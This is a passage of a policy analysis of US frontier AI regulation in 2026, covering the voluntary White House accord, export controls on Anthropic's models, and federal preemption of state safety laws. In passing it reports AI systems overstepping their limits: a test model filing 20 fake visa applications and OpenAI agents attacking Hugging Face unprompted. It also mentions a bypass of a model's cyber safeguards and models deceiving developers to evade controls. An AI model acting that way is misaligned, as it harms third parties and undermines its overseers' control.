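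All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, and the accord does not cancel them. But five other American signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the accord, which also contains fewer promises.

### Why "morally binding" has no legal force

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared the accord to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

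Unlike a constitution, the accord gives courts nothing to enforce. A promise to the government normally becomes a legal duty through a contract, a statute, a regulation or a court order. The accord is a statement of intent. The government gives the companies nothing in return for their promises, and there is no penalty for breaking them. As Mascellino notes, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

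The companies acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but that does not commit anyone to supporting a bill. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the statement a vague reference that preserves the possibility of tougher federal rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and did not ask for anything more.

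State law could unintentionally make parts of the accord binding. If a large developer includes the four promises in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, it must comply with them or risk a penalty. It can avoid this obligation by leaving the promises out.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the administration's AI task force. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

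At the same meeting, the SI Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to the Seoul commitments, and the report could recommend legislation. But a task force can use only the powers Congress has given the agencies behind it, and it cannot create new ones by adopting a charter.

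The accord had no dates, but the SI Force met the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, and they agreed on several. The table matches these dates to the four promises, using the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Promise in the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
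| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check. After 31 December, journalists and members of Congress can ask each company whether it has an auditor, much as METR could see after February 2025 which Seoul signatories had published frameworks.

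But the deadline is for hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The reported terms also don't require a company to name its auditor or publish the findings. OpenAI may be able to meet the hiring deadline by counting the outside evaluators it had already invited in.

The weakest deadline is for the board committees. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim" to have a committee meet by 31 January, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would not have broken the commitment.

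### Did incident reporting become mandatory in October?

Several outlets reported in October that the administration now required AI companies to report safety incidents. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), for example, described a "binding regulatory mechanism". The reports originated in a statement the SI Force gave to Axios, which published the story on 9 October as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

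An incident that Anthropic reported to the State Department on 8 October prompted the statement. A model the company was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems. The SI Force responded that companies had to disclose and remedy such incidents as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But its statement specified no means of enforcement or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

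The reports also identify no statute, regulation or executive order that would support the demand. Trump's June order on frontier models, the most likely source, contains no duty to report incidents. An agency normally needs authority from Congress to bind private companies, and it usually has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments first. A statement to a news outlet neither gives an agency that authority nor replaces the rulemaking process. A few days later, Semafor ran the headline *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

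The October requirement is therefore a political demand, but companies might well treat it as compulsory. The SI Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Anthropic in particular had reason to take the warning seriously, because the same administration had shut off the company's best models four months earlier.

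The demand covers some incidents that California's reporting law, SB 53, probably does not, such as twenty fake visa applications that hurt nobody. But California's attorney general can sue a large developer that ignores the state law's reporting duty.

The SI Force later tried to encourage reporting by urging federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could bring in more reports, as similar leniency does for airline pilots who report near misses. But federal agencies can waive only their own penalties, so they can't protect a company from a state attorney general or from a victim who sues for negligence. OpenAI has most reason to worry about those two threats after the Hugging Face attack.

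### Do companies need permission to release a model?

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, set up a review that is voluntary on paper. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order has no test for biological weapons or loss of control.

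Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This prevents officials from using the voluntary review as a legal basis for licensing, but doesn't stop them from using some other power to block a model, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form".

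On 4 August, leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a detailed version of the review. The administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders rely on accounts from people familiar with the meeting, which Nolan collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The review reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but the government has not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers should submit models that are almost ready to launch. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be left out.

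Under one reported term, a developer has to keep a model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access while the government reviews it. That would restrict internal use, unlike the licence in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. It would also bring the review closer to the Seoul promise, which covers development as well as release.

Critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval.

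Thierer's description is partly right. In June a developer other than Anthropic showed its new models to the government and, at officials' request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. The company called this a short-term step. Refusing would have broken no law, but the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its models two weeks before the company agreed, so it is hard to say that it agreed freely. A developer can still release a model without permission if it is willing to risk being forced to withdraw it.

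### The 18-day ban on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the effect a "global kill switch".

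The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. No independent evaluator settled the matter. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

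The department relaxed the rule on 26 June by letting selected organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Unlike the October demand, this order had a statutory basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Violating export controls can lead to large fines and, if the violation is wilful, prison.

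It is doubtful that these rules cover a chatbot. One question, raised in an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, is whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a reply. The department advised businesses in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Mayer Brown also considers it unprecedented to apply the military-intelligence regulation to every foreign person in the world.

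The government has answers to some of this. A model's weights fit the definition of controlled technology fairly well, and Rozenshtein thinks the rules arguably cover dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. He considers the legal framework at least plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it so quickly that a court may never decide who was right.

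The great advantage of using an export letter to enforce a promise to halt is speed. A letter on 7 March could have stopped most of the imaginary developer's release the next day. But the department would have had to learn of the test first, and no federal law requires the developer to report it. In the Fable case, the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. The letter would also let the developer keep training the model with American staff and, if it could verify nationality, sell it to American customers.

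The greater problem is the lack of a standard. Anthropic could not have known in advance what level of risk would lead to a ban, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed giving the government the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, and had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter gave the government that power without the assessors or the protection.

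### Punishing companies for what they said or did

The FTC could treat some broken safety promises as deception. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argues that the companies' own tests and public reports, which they promised in 2023, would give the commission evidence to use against them.

The December deadlines may help too, because it is easier to check whether a company has hired an external auditor than whether it has managed risk responsibly. But missing a deadline is not necessarily deceptive. The commission would have a stronger case if a company claimed to have an independent auditor and did not. Even then, a first case usually ends in an order to stop the deception, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order.

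No FTC case over a broken frontier safety promise has come to light. The nearest equivalent is California's suit against OpenAI under state law.

Securities law covers misleading statements that would matter to investors. One advantage over the FTC's powers is that investors can sue for their losses even if the government does nothing. Securities law may already have influenced Anthropic's November filing about its early-warning threshold, though it is impossible to know whether the company would have made that announcement without a pending share sale.

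Securities law lets a company sell a dangerous product as long as it describes the danger accurately. Anthropic, for example, warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu noted, citing Reuters. Such a warning protects the company because investors can't easily claim that it misled them. There is no known federal securities case over a frontier developer's safety commitments.

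Federal law also punishes hacking, and in his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. But the main hacking statute applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, so it fits a criminal who gives an agent a target much better than it fits OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to.

### Contracts, emergency powers and voluntary testing

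The government can set conditions for the AI it buys. It could refuse to buy models from any developer that lacks a safety framework or has not passed an outside audit. This could work without a new statute because most large American developers want government business. However, a company could avoid the conditions by giving up its federal contracts.

Trump has used purchasing rules to influence AI models, but for other purposes. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein considers the attempt legally dubious, and the company was still fighting it in court in June. Excluding one supplier after a dispute does little to make other suppliers safer, because they don't learn what standard they have to meet.

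The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president direct industry in the interests of national defence. President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), provides a precedent for applying it to AI. The order relied on the act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. In January 2024, the administration was preparing to enforce this requirement, Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024).

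That was a federal duty to share safety information, so it was a binding version of part of the Seoul text. It did not require a developer to pass a test or delay a release. It ended when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. A president could try to restore it, but most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and a developer could argue in court that routine safety reporting has too little to do with defence production.

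CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, relies on agreements with companies. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Government scientists can use such access to find dangers that a company has missed. But CAISI can test only what a company gives it, and it can't block a release or fine anyone. Trump's June order also gave the most important decisions to the National Security Agency, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role in designing the review.

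### How long would these powers last?

Anything a president does alone, a later president can usually undo alone. Some of these tools are still more durable than others.

| Tool | The most it can do to a frontier developer | How a later administration could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord and SI Force | Embarrass a company that misses a deadline | Ignore the accord or dissolve the task force |
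| Voluntary review under the June order | Delay a release if the company agrees | Revoke the order |
| Export control | Cut off foreign users, which may mean shutting down a model for everyone | Withdraw the letter |
| FTC action | Order a company to stop misleading consumers, and fine it if it disobeys | Stop bringing cases, though existing orders usually last for years |
| Securities law | Impose penalties for misleading investors | Stop bringing cases, though investors could still sue |
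| Procurement | Refuse to buy from a company | Change the terms of new contracts |
| Defense Production Act | Demand test results | Revoke the order, as Trump did |
| CAISI agreements | Test the models that a company provides | Let the agreements end |

FTC and securities actions are the hardest to undo, but they mainly concern what companies say. Export control comes closest to enforcing a halt, but the Commerce Department ended its ban with a single letter.

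A new federal law would leave the executive's existing powers in place unless Congress also limited them. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) warn that an administration could ignore a new system of audits and licences and keep sending export letters. They want Congress to make those letters follow the same standards as the rest of the law. That would be wise for decisions about whether a model is safe to release, but the government would still need to act quickly if, for example, a foreign military was about to obtain a model's weights. Congress should leave it an emergency power for such cases and require it to give reasons soon afterwards.

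## Would a federal law override state laws?

How far a federal AI law would override state laws depends mostly on what Congress writes in it. The discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from adding certain duties, with no end date. The newest bills would leave stronger state laws in place. So far, the only US laws designed to make parts of the Seoul commitments binding are state laws, and Congress could override them without enacting anything as strong.

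### Express, conflict and field preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law. This is called preemption, and courts recognise three kinds.

In express preemption, Congress states in the text of a federal law which state laws it displaces. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that small differences in wording can matter a great deal. A clause that displaces state laws "relating to" a subject covers any state law connected with it. The federal law on spam email is much narrower, displacing only state laws that expressly regulate such email.

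Courts often look at what a state law does rather than what the state calls it. Bullock gives the example of *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, but California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that were unable to walk. The court held that federal law overrode the sales ban because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state that could not regulate how companies train AI models probably could not ban the sale of models trained in a way it disliked.

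Conflict preemption can override a state law even if the federal law has no preemption clause. It applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Obstruction is harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. The Supreme Court blocked a negligence suit over a missing airbag because the suit would have undermined that choice, even though the federal statute preserved such suits. A federal AI law that preserved negligence suits might therefore still block some of them.

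Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example. States cannot set their own radiation rules for power stations, although they can refuse new stations on economic grounds. Frontier AI has no comparable federal system, so the argument for field preemption is weak today. It would be more plausible if Congress created a licensing system without addressing state law.

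### What a company owes under a floor, a ceiling and a freeze

A federal floor sets a minimum standard and lets states impose stricter rules. A federal ceiling bars stricter state rules, and a freeze does the same until a set date.

Suppose the invented developer discovers a critical safety incident on 1 June. Both federal and New York law cover the incident, which poses no imminent risk to life. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. The June draft allowed 15 days, as California does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

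| Federal rule | Report owed to New York | Report owed to the federal government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor | By 4 June | By 16 June |
| Ceiling | None | By 16 June |
| Three-year freeze, still in force | None | By 16 June |
| Freeze and federal duty both expired | By 4 June | None |
| Freeze expired, federal duty renewed | By 4 June | By 16 June |

If the federal law set only a minimum, the developer would probably send both reports at the same time. It could hardly argue that the two deadlines conflict, since reporting early to New York would not stop it from reporting to Washington. To escape the earlier state deadline, it would have to show that Congress meant the 15-day federal deadline to protect companies, perhaps by giving them time to repair a security flaw before more officials learned of it.

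A federal freeze would stop New York from enforcing its reporting deadline but would not repeal it. Once the freeze ended, the state should normally be able to enforce the law without passing it again. It probably could not punish a developer for a report missed during the freeze, because the developer had no duty to report at the time.

The fourth row shows the outcome under the June draft if Congress had done nothing further. The draft's federal reporting duty and the freeze would both have expired after three years, leaving the company subject to the state laws of 2026.

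The July bill shortened the federal deadline to 72 hours, so New York's is no longer stricter. The problem could return if California adopts the 48-hour deadline its advisers recommended in November.

### Two failed attempts in 2025

In 2025 Republicans tried to override state AI laws without creating federal duties in exchange. They put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and automated decisions. Senators discussed cutting it to five years, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played a leading part in defeating it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

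Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill for 2026. That also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

If the moratorium had passed, it would probably have kept California, New York and Illinois from enforcing the frontier laws they have since enacted. The vote is good evidence that senators would not remove state protections without getting something in return, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a bill that replaced state duties with federal ones, since they had not been offered one.

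### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump also signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 against state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" ones by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

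Trump's executive order could not override any state law by itself. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it can override state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Congress has not given the president a general power to cancel state AI laws. Trump's order also asked White House advisers to recommend preemption legislation (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*), which he would not have needed if the order had been enough.

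The remaining option is litigation, which is slow. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first refer a state law to the task force, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Until a court does so, companies have to obey the state law.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, it could argue, among other things, that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal law. Neither argument looks strong against the frontier laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although most of the farmers were elsewhere. That ruling makes the commerce argument harder to use against a law like California's SB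 53, which treats local and outside developers alike. The conflict argument requires a federal statute that the state law conflicts with, and Congress has passed none on frontier safety.

The first case used neither argument. On 9 April the AI company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. This appears to have been the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's legislators, already trying to amend the law, replaced it with a milder one.

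The case therefore settled nothing about preemption. There is no known federal suit against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, and no known ruling that the December order displaces a state law.

The threat of litigation also did not stop the states. Six months after the order, the Associated Press reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, including what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*). Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month.

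### The three-year freeze in the June draft

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that place "undue burdens" on developers. Obernolte and Trahan's narrower June draft would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not laws that apply to everyone or laws on how people use AI after its release.

Trahan's office acknowledged in an official FAQ that California would lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, Tech Times reported. The office also said in the FAQ that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". That word was reasonable for duties that the draft reproduced, such as publishing a safety framework, but misleading for the 72-hour deadline, which the draft omitted.

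Bullock thinks a court would have read the clause more broadly than its sponsors suggested. The draft defined development to include setting training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it was safe to release. A state law on children's chatbots might therefore be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock also expects that the draft would have preempted a Texas law that prohibits developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Tech Times, however, listed laws against such material among those that states would keep.

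The larger loss would have been laws that states had not yet written. Bullock points out that legislators designed the three existing frontier laws as a foundation, and that a freeze would block laws that build on them from 2027 through 2029. Three years is a long time in this field, since safety frameworks date only from 2023.

### What the July bill would stop states from doing

The FRONTIER Act replaces the freeze with a narrower clause. The July House text would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, child protection laws, and rules on how their own agencies buy and use AI.

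The clause covers less ground than the freeze, but it has no expiry date and does not define "new". The natural reading is that existing state laws survive but states cannot add to them. However, the clause forbids states to "enforce" as well as "adopt" new obligations, so a company could argue that "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements, even if a state enacted it years ago.

On either reading, the clause would block California's more modest proposals for a stricter law but might not block its most drastic one. The state could not require reports within 48 hours, send in independent testers, or make developers get approval before releasing a model, because the bill treats such approval as a form of outside verification. But the clause does not plainly forbid an emergency power to shut down a model, since a shutdown is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. A company challenging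 that power would have to rely on conflict preemption and argue in court that a state shutdown obstructs the bill's own system of emergency orders.

New York has a similar problem, because any duty its financial regulator added under the RAISE Act in the three areas would probably count as new. The act could survive but lose the regulator's power to add such duties, which is the feature most likely to strengthen it.

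### Later proposals and a comparison

According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill under discussion in the Senate in September would have overridden state AI laws, but Reuters had reported that it would override only laws on some of the risks it covered. If those risks were the biological and nuclear threats that Ted Cruz mentioned, states could have kept their rules on cyberattacks. Dividing the laws that way would have been awkward because a developer's framework under SB 53 covers all these risks in one document.

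| Proposal | State laws displaced | For how long | Federal duties in exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that restrict AI | Ten years, then five in a compromise | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry date | The same, with emergency orders |
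| Senate talks, September 2026 | Laws on some catastrophic risks | Not known | A duty of care and a power to block releases |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal law | Not applicable | Federal standards, approval or corrective orders, depending on the bill |

The late-2026 bills would set minimum standards that states could exceed, but their sponsors still need to explain how to tell which law is stronger. New York's deadline is shorter than the June draft's, but the draft covers some incidents in which nobody is hurt, so neither is stronger overall. Congress could avoid this problem by comparing duties one at a time, so that a state could keep its deadline even if federal law had a wider definition of an incident.

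### The argument for one national rule

Companies, the White House and the Cato Institute want a single federal rule in place of state laws. Their most familiar argument is that differing state laws raise costs. In the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), Bondi quoted Trump's warning that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" would be hardest on start-ups. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the patchwork could also leave America behind China.

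This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because only three states have frontier safety laws so far, and those laws are similar and place few duties on start-ups.

A better argument is that one state should not decide for the rest of the country. The White House calls AI development "inherently interstate", according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. A developer releases the same model across the country, so if California delayed a release, people in Ohio would have to wait too, although they cannot vote in California. Under a federal floor, the strictest large state can in effect set policy for everyone.

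The federal government could also regulate AI developers better than the states. Bullock observes that Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complex rules and could set minimum standards. Bullock adds that xAI can comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

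This argument strongly supports adding federal rules, but it justifies removing state rules only where two regulators would interfere with each other, for example by requiring incompatible security measures for the same test. Bullock therefore opposes the June draft's broad clause and favours "one-to-one preemption", which would replace each state duty with a working federal duty on the same subject.

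### The argument for a federal floor

On 16 September, a coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals asked Senate leaders for a federal floor. "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards," they wrote in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen, and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

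The main argument for letting states set stricter rules than federal law is that states can act when Congress does not. Three states have enacted frontier AI laws, and Congress has enacted none. If models become more dangerous in 2028, a state could respond that year, but under a federal ceiling the country would have to wait for Congress to agree again. Brad Carson, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the June draft for turning a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

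A floor also gives the public a second enforcer, which matters because a federal administration may be close to the industry or busy with other work. The suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack came from California's attorney general. It relies on general state laws, which the June and July texts would both largely preserve. But with only those laws, a state would have to prove an unfair practice or a public nuisance, which is harder than proving that a company missed a deadline.

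Some supporters of a federal floor would accept an alternative. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would accept a federal copy of his state's framework. Public Knowledge, which signed the September letter, had endorsed the FRONTIER Act in July, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because the bill would stop states from adding duties in the areas that the letter treats as most important. The group may have judged that the federal audits and emergency orders outweighed the limits on states.

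On balance, the case for a floor is stronger while federal rules remain untested. A floor's main drawback is duplication, which states can reduce by accepting federal reports in place of their own. A ceiling that proves too low is much harder to correct. Congress could also choose something in between, as it did for car pollution. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can apply for a waiver, and other states can copy its rules.

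### When a federal law would leave companies less bound

A federal law would weaken companies' obligations if it removed state duties and created no federal ones, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. The White House proposal of March 2026 carries a similar risk. Trump's advisers asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

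A federal law with real duties could still leave a gap before those duties take effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish and follow a framework, but the clause on state laws has no such delay. If a court decided that "new" obligations included existing ones, SB 53's framework duty could become unenforceable immediately. For up to a year, a company could then break its own safety promises without violating either law. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty begins.

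Some companies could also be covered by California's definition but not the FRONTIER Act's. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year, and has spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. California treats it as a large developer and requires it to follow a framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. On the broad reading of "new", the company would permanently lose its main safety duty.

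The June draft did not require a report when a model deceived its developer to get around controls, though SB 53 requires one in some cases. Bullock also notes that the draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law but not those who warned of a serious danger that broke no law. California protects both, but it is unclear whether that protection would have remained in force under the freeze.

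Lawyers disagree about whether the draft's penalties were weaker too. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks they may have been, because New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations and do not clearly limit the total penalty for one day. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* argues that the federal penalties were much larger, because each day of a breach would count separately. IAPP is probably right about the breaches that matter most, since a company that ignored its framework for a month could owe $30 million.

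Larger penalties have little effect unless someone sues. Like the June draft, the July bill lets state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, which partly makes up for the limits on state law. But the US attorney general can also sue, and while that federal case continues, no state can sue the company over the same violations and any state case already under way must stop. The state can resume its case only if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply. If the state's own frontier law had survived, its attorney general could still enforce that law.

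## Can a bill pass Congress and be signed?

A frontier safety bill has a realistic chance of passing the new Congress, but President Trump could veto it. From 3 January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they need four Republicans in the Senate to end debate. Trump said in September that AI needed no guardrails except a strong and smart president. Overriding a veto would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

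### How many Republican votes each step needs

Democrats have won their largest House majority in more than 30 years (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Republicans have 173 seats, and two Louisiana races go to runoffs on 12 December (Commander 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The Democrats' Senate total includes two members who caucus with the party (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

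The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee | A majority of the committee | None |
| House floor | 218 of 435 | None, even if 42 Democrats vote no |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Senate passage | A simple majority | None |
| Agreement between the chambers | A majority in each for the same text, and 60 senators to end debate again | 4 |
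| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 30, or 28 if Democrats win both runoffs |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

Democrats will have majorities on the committees that handle AI, but a chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote. Two House chairs could hold up the FRONTIER Act if the House again refers it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

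The Senate is harder because 41 senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Democrats could abolish it with a simple majority vote, as Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Chuck Schumer, the incoming majority leader, has not committed himself. He said on 1 December that his colleagues would discuss it "at great length" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

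Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argues that ending the filibuster may not matter until 2029, because Trump could veto whatever Democrats passed. This is probably true of AI legislation. Without the filibuster, Democrats could send Trump a stricter bill, but a bill that passed without Republican support would have little chance of surviving a veto.

Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, have proposed a smaller change that might help more: letting bipartisan bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. Several of the frontier AI bills have sponsors from both parties, so they might qualify, depending on how the Senate defined "bipartisan". The proposal needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want the Senate to vote before Daines leaves in January.

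Floor time is also scarce. Breaking a filibuster can use up to 30 hours of it, and the plan Schumer gave colleagues for his first 100 days emphasised health care and tariffs, according to Mesa.

Once both chambers have passed a bill, they must agree on identical text. Senators can filibuster the compromise too, so House negotiators could lose the four Republicans' votes by insisting on stricter penalties, for example.

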